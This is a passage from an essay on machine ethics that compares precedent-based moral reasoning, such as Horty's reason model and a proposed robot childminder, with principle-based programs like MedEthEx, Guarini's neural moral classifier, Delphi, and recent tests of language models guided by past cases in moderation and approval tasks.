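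Utilitarians have used the comparison to defend themselves, since Ross's duties must be quantified just as pleasure must. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, go further and claim that their version of utilitarianism reaches the same verdict as the Andersons' duties when a robot must decide whether to override an elderly patient's autonomy. If they are right, the robot's success in that case is not evidence for Ross over Bentham. The Andersons abandoned Jeremy because of cases such as killing one person to save five, which are very different from anything they tested.

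### Eighteen cases

MedEthEx covers one question, with two possible answers and 18 kinds of patient. The Andersons have always presented this as a beginning. They chose an advisory program partly so that it could help a small group of people in a limited number of circumstances and difficult decisions could go back to a human. They also expect each field, from law to journalism, to have its own duties and need its own principle.

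A wider domain would need many more cases. If the difference between two actions on each duty can be any whole number from −4 to +4, there are $9^3=729$ combinations for three duties and $9^7$, or nearly 4.8 million, for Ross's seven. The number of training cases need not grow as fast, since one case can settle many others, but somebody would still have to find cases close to every point where the verdict changes.

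Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether MedEthEx's principle works in other dilemmas that involve the same three duties. The published rules already give contradictory answers in a simple one. Suppose a patient is equally happy with either of two treatments. The first would prevent some harm, and the second would greatly improve her life. The first is better by 2 on non-maleficence and worse by 4 on beneficence, and the two are equal on autonomy. Line 3 of the rules makes the first treatment preferable, while line 4 makes the second preferable.

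This never happens in the original 18 cases, because the same action always prevents the harm and brings the benefit. The program therefore didn't learn how the two duties compare when they conflict. The Andersons could add the new case to the training set, and the program would revise its rules. But an ethicist would have to say which treatment is right, and a hospital already using the old rules would have to notice the contradiction before it affected a patient's care.

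## Precedent as a constraint on new decisions

The Andersons derive a principle from past cases and use it to decide new ones. Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, can decide cases without first forming a principle. A judge reads the earlier decisions and has to reach one that fits with them, even if nobody has stated a rule that covers them all. A small group of logicians thinks a machine could build up its moral knowledge in the same way.

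### Following and distinguishing

Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a speech that a judge without precedents would be sitting under a metaphorical palm tree, doing whatever he or she thinks right. Precedents prevent this but leave later judges some freedom.

*Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property held for someone else. The woman who receives it pays nothing and doesn't know about the wrong, and the court orders her to return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedent, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. A court that can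 neither distinguish nor overrule a binding precedent has to follow it, even if it thinks the earlier court was wrong.

Many theorists, including Joseph Raz, hold that a precedent lays down a rule. On this view the first court made a rule about people who receive trust property without paying, and the second court added an exception. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Lamond argued that this fits badly with distinguishing. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, yet it may distinguish the higher court's decisions, so on the rule view junior judges are constantly rewriting their superiors' rules. (McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, complains that Lamond describes Raz's account inaccurately.)

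Lamond proposed instead that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in a particular case, which later courts must treat as correct. The first court decided that the owner's claim outweighed the recipient's good faith. A later court can decide that the loan changes the balance, but it cannot hold that good faith alone entitles someone to keep the property, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and the first decision would then have been wrong.

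### Horty's reason model

John Horty, whose default logic dealt with the stolen book, turned Lamond's idea into a formal theory called the reason model. It describes a situation $X$ by its factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. A decided case is a triple

$$c=(X,R,o)$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $R$ is the reason for it. The reason is a set of factors on the winning side that the decision-maker thought sufficient to outweigh everything on the losing side. It need not include every factor in the winner's favour.

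Such a decision ranks some sets of factors above others. Let $A$ be a set of factors favouring the losing side, and $B$ a set favouring the winning side. Then the case gives $B$ priority over $A$ under this condition:

$$A\prec_c B \iff A\subseteq X_{\text{losing}}\ \text{ and }\ R\subseteq B$$

The reason outweighed all the losing side's factors together, so it would also outweigh any subset of them, and adding factors to the reason can only strengthen it.

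A case base is inconsistent if one case gives $A\prec B$ and another gives $B\prec A$. The model requires only that a new decision, with its reason, leave a consistent case base consistent. It follows from the definition that two opposite decisions conflict exactly when each one's reason was also present in the other case.

### Two accidents and a wedding

The skipped lunch and the nurse's shift can serve as precedents, along with a new invented case in which a best man drove past a stranger with a flat tyre to get to a wedding on time. The outcomes are "help" and "keep the promise". "Dependants" means other people's safety depends on the promise, and "unrepeatable" means the occasion happens only once.

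| Precedent | Factors for helping | Factors for keeping | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | need, neighbour | promise | Help | need |
| Nurse | need, injury | promise, dependants | Keep | dependants |
| Wedding | need | promise, unrepeatable | Keep | unrepeatable |

Among other things, these decisions establish the following priorities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\{\text{promise}\} &\prec \{\text{need}\}\\
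\{\text{need},\text{injury}\} &\prec \{\text{dependants}\}\\
\{\text{need}\} &\prec \{\text{unrepeatable}\}
\end{aligned}
$$

In Ross's accident, the factors for helping are need and injury, and the only factor for keeping the promise is the promise itself. Someone who drives on would have to give the promise as her reason, which would imply $\{\text{need},\text{injury}\}\prec\{\text{promise}\}$. But in the lunch case, need already outweighed the promise, so need and injury together must outweigh it too. The precedents therefore require her to stop. The nurse's case also involved an injury, but it has no bearing here because the reason for that decision was the waiting patients, and there are none in this case.

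A best man on his way to a wedding comes upon the victims of a second accident. He may drive on, giving the unrepeatable occasion as his reason, because that factor was absent from the lunch case. He may also stop, provided his reason includes the injury. If he said only that somebody needed help, he would contradict the earlier wedding case, in which somebody also needed help. So the precedents leave the outcome open but restrict the reasons he can give. If he stops because of the injury, he establishes $\{\text{promise},\text{unrepeatable}\}\prec\{\text{injury}\}$, and any later best man in his position must also stop.

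The first best man distinguished the lunch case. One could describe this as amending a rule from "break a promise if somebody needs help" to "break a promise if somebody needs help, unless the occasion is unrepeatable". Lawyers allow such a change if it only narrows the old rule and the narrower rule still supports the old result. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty presents two apparently different models of constraint and proves them equivalent. He concludes that courts are best seen as gradually building a shared priority ordering on reasons, rather than making and amending rules.

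He also described a simpler result model, which ignores the stated reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats it as the special case in which the reason always contains every factor that favours the winning side. On that model the lunch case would not settle Ross's accident, because the accident victims are not neighbours. The result model is more cautious, but it loses the information that being a neighbour had nothing to do with the decision.

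### A robot childminder

In their 2022 paper "Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning", Ilaria Canavotto, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, and Horty proposed using this method to give machines normative knowledge. Canavotto summarised the project in a talk reported by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues in *Normative Reasoning for AI*. She described a body of norms that people build in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and discussed a robot childminder as a possible application.

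In an invented example of how this might work, a girl asks her family's robot whether she may cycle to a friend's house. The robot has no precedent, so it asks her father, who says yes because the friend lives nearby, although it is getting dark. The robot stores the facts, the answer and the reason. The next evening, her brother asks the same thing as it is getting dark again, and the robot lets him go without asking anyone. On the third evening it is also raining, which no precedent covers, so the robot asks their mother. She says no because the road is slippery, and from then on the robot treats rain as a stronger reason than a short distance.

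Each parent has decided a case that came up, without writing a rule about cycling. Each has to respect the other's decisions, so the resulting order of priorities belongs to the family. The robot can tell the boy why he has to stay at home by citing the evening when his mother said no and her reason, whereas W.D. could have given him only a list of weights.

The proposal is meant to avoid both writing all the norms down by hand, which takes too long, and having a system learn them from data, since it may learn something other than what its trainers intended. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) supports a project called AXAIS, and its *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023* gives the same two reasons for the project. The computer scientist Agata Ciabattoni leads AXAIS with Horty and Cristinel Mateis. They want to combine language models with logic and legal reasoning.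 A German summary by WWTF mentions translating large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain.

Most of the work published in 2025 is theoretical and deals with conflicting precedents, factors that depend on other factors, and the ranks of different courts. Canavotto's list of publications includes several such papers but none that tests a childminder. So nobody has yet shown that parents would give their reasons consistently enough for the method to work, or that they would put up with the questions.

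### When a factor changes sides

The model works only if we know in advance which side each factor favours. According to holism, this is not possible in general, as Dancy's examples of the stolen book and the unjust law are meant to show.

In the stolen book example, suppose "borrowed from Ann" counts for taking the book to Ann, and "stolen" counts for taking it to the library. A decision to take it to the library because it is stolen gives $\{\text{borrowed}\}\prec\{\text{stolen}\}$, and the verdict is right. But the model represents the theft as outweighing the loan, whereas Dancy thinks the theft cancels the loan's force altogether.

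The difference can affect later verdicts. Suppose Ann needs the book for an exam. Under the model, somebody could decide that her need alone doesn't justify giving her the stolen book, but that her need and the loan together do. If the theft has cancelled the loan, the loan can't add to the case for giving her the book.

A designer can fix this by using more specific factors, such as "borrowed from its rightful owner", but only after somebody has noticed the problem. By then, the robot may already have given a stolen book to a thief.

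Canavotto and Horty's later work on hierarchies of factors suggests a better answer. In these models, simple facts support or oppose intermediate concepts, which in turn bear on the final outcome. Whether Sam owes the book to Ann could be such a concept, with the loan counting for it and the theft against it. If precedents settle that he doesn't owe it to her, the loan can't affect the final decision in any other way, so it can't be added to her exam as a reason in her favour. Similarly, breaking a law could support both "undermines public order" and "protests against an injustice", which favour opposite sides. A fact's overall effect is therefore no longer fixed, which accounts for Dancy's best-known examples. Each link still has a fixed direction, though, so a holist can repeat the objection about the individual links.

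### Naming the factors

Someone also has to decide what the factors are. In a famous case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The relevant factor might be that the manufacturer made a drink, a product to be consumed, or any article that could cause injury if made negligently. If the factor is that it made a drink, the precedent would not help someone poisoned by a pie. Judges settle the level of generality by reading the whole judgment, and sometimes it remains unclear. A robot has much less information for settling it when a father says only "because it's nearby".

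Hierarchies help here too, because people can decide by precedent whether a concept applies. A family might have decided that a child locked out at night is an emergency but a flat car battery is not. This resembles McLaren's idea that engineers learn what a provision means from its applications, although SIROCCO uses those applications to find relevant material, while here they constrain later decisions. In a talk described in the University of Maryland Department of Philosophy's *Ilaria and Jeff at workshop in York* (2023), Canavotto proposed explaining a decision by showing how the basic facts support the higher-level concepts, rather than by citing a similar case.

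Trevor Bench-Capon, a longtime AI and law researcher, objected that hierarchical models ignore how strongly a concept applies. A broken leg and a grazed knee may both count as injuries, but a broken leg is a better reason for missing a wedding. In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply that some of his examples treat the concept as a matter of degree, and that van Woerkom's version of the model for features that come in degrees can handle them. This seems right, but it requires the people who encode cases to also record how bad each injury is.

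A more serious difficulty is that the model has no way of separating good distinctions from bad ones. In the table of precedents, both cases that favoured keeping the promise involved strangers. Suppose a second nurse wants to leave her patients to help a neighbour start her car. She can give "my neighbour needs help" as her reason without contradicting any precedent, because nobody in the first nurse's case was a neighbour. The precedents would then forbid her to leave for an injured stranger but allow it for a neighbour's flat battery.

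Lamond would not accept her distinction. In his view, a later court may distinguish a precedent only if the new fact makes a better case against the earlier result than the earlier facts did. The formal model leaves this judgement to the decision-maker, and Horty holds that judges reason in the ordinary way within the limits that precedent sets. A machine would be dangerous if it treated every decision its precedents allow as a good one.

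### Mistakes that bind

Suppose the second best man, who came upon the accident, had driven on because the wedding was unrepeatable, and the family had accepted this without much thought. The case base now contains $\{\text{need},\text{injury}\}\prec\{\text{unrepeatable}\}$. Later, the robot is driving a child to a one-time school play when it passes somebody injured at the roadside. The precedent requires it to drive on. With W.D., later training cases could gradually shift the weights away from a bad verdict. Under precedent, the mistaken decision stays fully binding until somebody overrules it or finds a new factor that distinguishes the later case.

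Overruling a precedent also takes more than deleting the case. If the robot stored its own decision about the school play as another precedent, with the same reason, the bad priority would remain after the wedding case was deleted. A designer should therefore keep people's decisions separate from those the robot derived from them, and record which precedents each derived decision relied on.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, individuals don't normally treat their own past moral decisions as binding. If they doubt an earlier decision, they think about the question again. Courts have reasons to follow precedent, including that it is unfair to treat people differently when their cases are alike and that people need to be able to plan. A machine that serves a family or a hospital is in some ways more like a court than a private person. These reasons can justify sticking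 to a doubtful decision about bicycles, but they are much weaker when consistency would mean leaving another injured person by the road because somebody left the first one.

Real case bases contain contradictions as well as mistakes. Di Florio (2024) notes in *When Precedents Clash* that Horty's models assume a case base in which no earlier decision has violated the constraint. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a trade secrets example in which this assumption fails. One court finds for the plaintiff, and another finds for the defendant although the plaintiff's position is stronger than in the first case. A third case can then arise that should go to the plaintiff under the first precedent and to the defendant under the second.

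Canavotto developed a suggestion of Horty's for such situations, most recently in the 2025 article "Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents". The revised requirement is that a new decision must not add any new conflict to the case base. Suppose somebody drove past a stranger with a flat tyre to avoid missing a haircut, and his friends approved because he had booked it. This decision conflicts with the lunch case, so both $\{\text{need}\}\prec\{\text{promise}\}$ and $\{\text{promise}\}\prec\{\text{need}\}$ are now on record. Under the original requirement, no decision about Ross's accident could make the case base consistent, so the model gives no guidance. Under the revised one, the driver must still stop, because driving on would rank the promise above need and injury together. That would contradict the lunch case in a way that the haircut did not, while stopping adds no new conflict. Only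 somebody in the same position as the man with the haircut would be free to choose either option.

This repair limits the damage from a contradiction but doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong. Courts have other ways to settle that. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) builds on Canavotto's work with hierarchies and gives an example of how the model can include the date of a decision and the rank of the court. A family could decide that the latest decision prevails, though it may find it harder to agree on which parent ranks higher.

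Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, add a statistical method resembling naive Bayes to the result model. Naive Bayes treats pieces of evidence as independent and adds up their log-odds. The method can produce an answer when precedents conflict, but a mistake repeated ten times may count as strong evidence. A designer who uses it for moral decisions needs some reason to think most of the stored decisions are right.

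### The cases left open

The six factors in the wedding example produce 16 possible situations in which somebody has made a promise and somebody else needs help. The three original precedents settle nine of them.

| | Promise only | Promise, dependants | Promise, unrepeatable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need only | Help | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Need, injury | Help | Keep | Open | Keep |
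| Need, neighbour | Help | Open | Open | Open |
| All three | Help | Open | Open | Open |

If the second best man stops because of the injury, his decision settles two of the seven open situations, his own and the one in which the victim is also a neighbour. But every new factor that people recognise doubles the number of situations, and a childminder would need dozens of factors. Many of the combinations would never occur, but nobody can say beforehand which ones.

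Canavotto and Horty's method at least shows when the precedents don't settle a case. MedEthEx's training cases left two kinds of patient undecided, but it gave advice on them in the same way as on the rest. A machine that follows precedent could have told the doctor that these two were undecided and asked for a ruling.

Asking takes time, and someone has to be there to answer. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), which cites Canavotto and Horty's proposal, describes a method that fills the gaps by estimating the weights of reasons from decided cases. It reports accuracy of at least 95% under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80% when the training data covers only a small share of the possible cases. The method can also handle noisy and even inconsistent data. A robot could use such an estimate when it cannot reach anybody, but it should not store the result as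 a precedent, because no one has decided the case.

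## Whether similar cases can be recognised without principles

A robot that follows precedent depends on people who already know what makes two cases alike. The parents name the factors for it, just as the person who encoded SIROCCO's cases picked out the facts that had mattered to the board. Generalists think that anyone who can pick out what matters in this way must already have principles, even if she has never put them into words.

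Their suspicion is easy to understand, because any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, proves this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* by pointing out that the people in two different cases are alike in not being identical to one fish, in not being identical to two fish, and so on without end. Someone who compares Ross's accident with the skipped lunch has to ignore these similarities and notice the promise. A generalist can explain that she does this because she has a principle about promises and none about fish. In a 2013 article in the journal *Topoi*, Guarini recalls that the legal scholar Scott Brewer called theorists "mystics" if they denied that an analogy involves any deduction.

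Guarini built his neural networks to test Dancy's suggestion that such systems can learn right from wrong without moral principles. A network follows rules for adjusting its connections, but these are arithmetic rules and don't mention killing or promises.

### Jack and Jill

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's first experiment, in which he trained a network on 22 cases. Jack killing Jill was labelled permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but not in one where he made a lot of money. The network then classified another 38 cases fairly well. But it could pick up a bias against one sex unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing the same things with the same verdicts.

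The later version, the Moral Case Classifier, is a simple recurrent network, which reads a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and a single output unit. The context units keep a copy of the hidden values and feed it back when the next phrase arrives, so the hidden units gradually build up a representation of the whole case. In outline,

$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=g(Vh_t)$$

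where $x_t$ stands for the numbers that encode phrase $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden values and $y_t$ for the output. Training adjusts the weights $W$, $U$ and $V$ to bring the output close to 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

The network's cases involve only two people (Jack and Jill), two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. In one case, Jill is permitted to kill Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, when this saves many innocent lives. In another, Jack is forbidden to take revenge on Jill by allowing her to die.

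Guarini trained networks in two ways. In straight training, the target output stays at 0 until the network has received the entire case. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case while the phrases are still coming in. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that straight training couldn't train. The network had 24 hidden units, and smaller versions didn't learn reliably.

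Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. In the most interesting test cases, somebody escapes a burden that another person has imposed. The training set contained four such cases in which the person kills, all impermissible, and four in which she allows someone to die, all permissible. The test set contained 33 of each kind, and the network classified all 66 correctly. So it could generalise, though only to new combinations of phrases from its training cases.

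### A map of moral cases

Guarini took the imposed burden from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. Thomson imagines that music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. She argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people think that you may disconnect yourself but that the woman may not end her pregnancy, because disconnecting only allows someone to die whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to judge as they do. He wanted to know how two cases could seem similar to somebody who judges them differently.

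After the network has processed a case, its 24 hidden values define a point in a 24-dimensional space, which Guarini treats as the network's map of moral similarity. He applied principal component analysis, which redraws the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation between cases as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first axis neatly separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering generally moved it towards the permissible end. The network produced this map as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being told which cases were similar.

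To compare a case with a whole group, Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the group and $\Sigma$ describes how widely it spreads in each direction. In one dimension, this is the distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a case lies 6 units from the centre of a scattered group with a standard deviation of 3, and 4 units from the centre of a tight group with a standard deviation of 1. The distances are 2 and 4, so the case counts as closer to the scattered group, although that group's centre is further away.

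Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, discusses a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden. The killing frees her from nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, as he had trained it to, but placed it closer on its map to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini thinks something similar may happen in a person who condemns abortion after rape and is then surprised by how much the violinist case bothers her.

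### Did the network learn standards?

Guarini considers three explanations of how killing and escape from a burden combine in the network. Killing might count in favour of an act and escape against it, the reverse might hold, or the combination might have an effect of its own that cannot be divided between the two.

He ruled out the first by giving the network the bare case "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence. The network had never trained on such a case, and it output "impermissible". He then replaced the verb with a meaningless pattern, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden, and the network output "permissible". Both results favour the second explanation.

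Guarini uses the map to answer the further objection that the two features count separately when they occur apart but fuse when they occur together. Fusion, he argues, would leave unexplained why killing reliably moves cases one way and escape the other, and why killing to escape a burden lies closer to permissible acts than to killing for money. He infers that escape counts for more than killing in the weights that build the map ($W$ and $U$), while killing counts for more in the weights that produce the verdict ($V$). He calls this a weak contributory standard, meaning that a feature always counts in the same direction but its strength can vary, as it does here between the two stages.

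His chapter also explains the surprising case more simply. Jill's reasons appeared in many training cases, and many of those were permissible. That fits with contributory standards, but one would expect the same result from any system that classifies a case by the verdicts its features usually accompany.

Dancy can accept most of this, because he doesn't believe that reasons fuse into indivisible wholes. Guarini knows this, so he also argues against weaker forms of holism. He says that if features had no tendencies outside the particular case, a learner could only memorise verdicts one by one and would have nothing to apply to a new case. Dancy sees the same danger, which is partly why he accepts default reasons.

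The network can't decide between Guarini's standards and Dancy's defaults, because its training cases largely determined what it could learn. If killing counts against an act in every training verdict, the network has no occasion to learn anything else. A network can also learn a feature that loses its force. In the stolen book case, let $b$ be 1 if Sam borrowed the book from Ann and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if she stole it and 0 otherwise. A single hidden unit is enough:

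$$h=\max(0,\,b+s-1),\qquad \text{score for returning it to Ann}=b-h$$

If Ann didn't steal the book, Sam's borrowing it raises the score from 0 to 1. If she did, the score is 0 whether Sam borrowed it or not, so the loan is no reason to return it. If the score were $b-2h$ instead of $b-h$, borrowing a stolen book would count against returning it. Guarini warns that what holds for a network of 57 units may not hold for more complex systems.

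This formula is itself a principle, as a generalist will point out, but nobody could read a principle off a network with billions of weights. Guarini calls a standard surveyable if a person can use it as a premise in reasoning about what to do. A principle that filled a thousand volumes of an encyclopaedia would not be surveyable, though a computer might be able to use it, since he estimates that the 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would fill about as many.

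Guarini then describes a possibility between generalism and particularism. Moral features might have strong tendencies that mathematicians could describe and learners would need, but with too many exceptions for anyone to list. The need for tendencies would support generalism, and the number of exceptions would support particularism. He doesn't claim that morality is like this, only that philosophers would have been unlikely to think of it if they had considered only sentences.

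### Changing a verdict by comparing cases

Guarini's second argument is about people who revise their judgements. His first network could classify cases but, according to Wallach, could not derive a principle or explain its verdicts. Guarini thought more developed moral machines would need to do both.

Contrast cases, which match in every respect but one, show why. Suppose a woman condemns Jill for killing Jack to escape a burden but excuses her for letting him die for the same reason. Once someone puts the two cases side by side, she has to decide whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies opposite verdicts. If she decides it doesn't, she has to change one of them. The network can keep giving both verdicts indefinitely, because nothing in it responds to the mismatch between its map and its output.

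Guarini describes the woman's obligation as a kind of coherence. Anyone who admits that two cases are morally similar but treats them differently must explain the difference. She can't meet this obligation by checking all her judgements at once. With 100 cases there are a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other", and using a truth table to test them all for consistency would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps. People therefore revise their views a few cases at a time, by putting into words what they think makes the difference. Guarini thinks the sense that two cases are similar may come from standards hidden in the brain's connections, but that arguing about the similarity requires explicit standards. He concludes that particularists underestimate the role of some principles.

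In his example of such an argument, a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and everyone inside will die unless they kill him. Many people think they may kill him, and some of Guarini's colleagues doubted that there was still a moral reason not to. He asks them to compare two variations. In one, the people inside can escape by gravely wounding the man, and in the other they need only ask him to make an effort. The original case is much more like the first variation than the second, which would be hard to explain if saving everyone had removed the moral reason not to kill him.

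A particularist can agree with all of that. Dancy allows that killing can keep its usual force in the cave case and denies only that it must do so in every case. Guarini replies that, under Dancy's test, a default reason needs explaining only when it fails to count in its usual way, whereas his colleagues wanted an explanation of why killing still counted. But they may have been puzzled only because people lose sight of a reason once something outweighs it.

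The particularist can also reply that Guarini's argument conflates giving a reason with stating a general principle, and fitting a standard with using it. The woman who compares killing with letting die has to state a reason for treating the cases differently, but she need not claim that it makes the same difference in every other case. And a network's behaviour may fit a standard that the network does not use, just as a planet's path fits the law of gravitation without the planet using that law.

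These are good replies, but the particularist can't take them too far. Comparing cases would be pointless if a feature's effect in one gave no indication of its effect in the next. The method needs at least a presumption that these effects carry over, which Dancy's default reasons provide and a more radical particularism does not. An abstract for a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, argues that the more radical versions create difficulties for connectionist AI as well as symbolic AI, so switching from written rules to neural networks doesn't by itself resolve them.

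### Delphi

Delphi learned from far more cases than Guarini's network did, and its cases were written in ordinary English. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They took a language model of 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers. The earlier preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), says that these judgements came unchanged from existing datasets.

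On examples from the same collection that it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. With only a thousandth of the training data, it still reached 86.9%. GPT-3 managed 60.2%, or 82.8% when the prompt included some worked examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. (All of these models are now several generations old.)

Delphi's answers also changed with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind by adding details to simple acts. Delphi's answers always matched people's judgements on whether each added detail made the act better or worse, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also considered how much better or worse.

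Dancy might take the bear examples as support for particularism, since the child's presence affects the verdict differently in different cases. But the principle "don't kill animals except to protect someone" gives the same three verdicts, and a memory of similar sentences might too. The verdicts alone don't show which of these produced them.

The Japan Times (2021) reported a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil in which Delphi approved of killing one person to save 100 others but not of killing one to save 101. Delphi had not learned the principle that saving more lives is at least as good a reason to act as saving fewer. The Andersons' programs were built to avoid this kind of error, since they extend a verdict from one case to any other in which every duty supports it at least as strongly. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*,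 Delphi's designers also found that it struggled with possibly illegal acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

Jiang and colleagues tested one principle more directly. They combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Someone who believes that everybody has these rights will agree with all 8,094 statements. Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "*should* have the right" reduced the errors to 0.2%. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is, so not all of the errors are moral mistakes. But the errors weren't spread evenly across groups, as they would be if Delphi applied a principle about everyone and made occasional mistakes.

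It also matters whose judgements Delphi learned. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticised the preprint for calling its data diverse without giving information about the annotators, and criticised Delphi for judging short snippets of text without context. The 2025 article describes the annotators as mainly educated, white Americans. It also acknowledges that Delphi described eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

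Delphi's designers added principles in response to some of its failures, such as its trouble with unusual questions like whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Their hybrid system splits such a question into parts and paraphrases it. Delphi then judges each part and paraphrase, while ten moral rules drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including one against killing, supply further judgements. The system keeps the set of judgements that best satisfies the logical links between them and discards the rest. This resembles Guarini's picture of fast classification with explicit reasoning on top. However, the designers added the rules for practical reasons, and a particularist could also use rules as a safeguard against errors.

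### Giving precedents to language models

A current language model can read a judged case in its prompt without new training. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes collecting such cases to guide AI systems, and cites Aamodt and Plaza's four-step cycle. According to the legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers built a collection by starting with a few seed cases and asking experts which dimensions a good answer should depend on. A language model then varied the seed cases along those dimensions to produce many more.

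To take an invented example, a seed case might be a tenant who asks a chatbot whether he can stop paying rent. Lawyers might suggest that the answer should depend on his country and whether he has already received an eviction notice. The model would then write versions that vary the country and whether there is a notice, and people would judge how the chatbot should respond to each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this has two advantages over giving a model a list of principles. People can often agree about a case when they can't agree about a principle, and detailed examples depend less on how the model understands an abstract word. (The paper's author has since begun working with the researchers.) But the experts' dimensions already identify which features the model should pay attention to, which is the part of a principle's role that the fish example showed to be necessary. The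 dimensions still fall short of contributory standards because they don't specify which way a feature counts.

Most of the recent experiments concern content moderation and customer requests, where there are many past decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents CaseLaw, a system that extracts the main features of a comment, retrieves similar past decisions and treats them as votes. Its designers tested it on comments from three Reddit communities and compared it with three other methods, including one that put a few examples in the prompt.

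| Community | Few examples: precision / recall | CaseLaw: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| braincels | 68.3% / 69.8% | 87.9% / 90.3% |
| theredpill | 64.9% / 69.2% | 86.7% / 92.1% |
| chapotraphouse | 70.6% / 67.1% | 89.8% / 90.5% |

CaseLaw had the best precision and recall in all three communities. These figures come from its designers and measure agreement with labels already in the dataset. They suggest that precedents can guide moderation well without giving the model a written policy. They don't show that precedents can do this without principles, because whoever designed the extraction step had to decide which features of a comment to record.

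*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compares written rules with precedents on Reddit comments and reports a less favourable result. For each comment, a model could receive all the community's rules, the five most similar past decisions, or only the rules that those decisions supported. The results for one model, Jev-compact, include two set-ups with all the rules.

| Input to Jev-compact | Correct on rule-breaking comments | Correct on innocent comments | Average |
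|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, first set-up | 35.3% | 61.4% | 48.4% |
| All rules, second set-up | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Precedents only | 26.5% | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| Rules that the precedents support | 28.7% | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| (Always answering "no violation") | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Precedents raised the average, but only because the model left alone more of the comments that broke no rule. It did worse on comments that did break one. Once the precedents had narrowed down the rules, the model did about as well reading those rules as reading the precedents. A second model, Laya, did better with precedents than with all the rules, but still scored below the 50% that a moderator could get by never removing anything.

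A model that receives written rules may not use all of them either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked several models to apply a moderation policy and found that their decisions agreed closely, but that they cited only a few of the rules. In one pair, neither model ever cited 36.7% of the rules. A model can leave out a rule that influenced its decision or cite one that didn't, so these citations are weak evidence about which principles, if any, produced the decisions.

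*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates the effect of a precedent's outcome from that of its facts. It gave three language models fictional or specially written requests for refunds, warranty repairs and claims, along with written rules and similar past cases. The requests were close calls for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The recorded outcomes made all three models more likely to decide the same way. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of the past cases made them less likely to do so.

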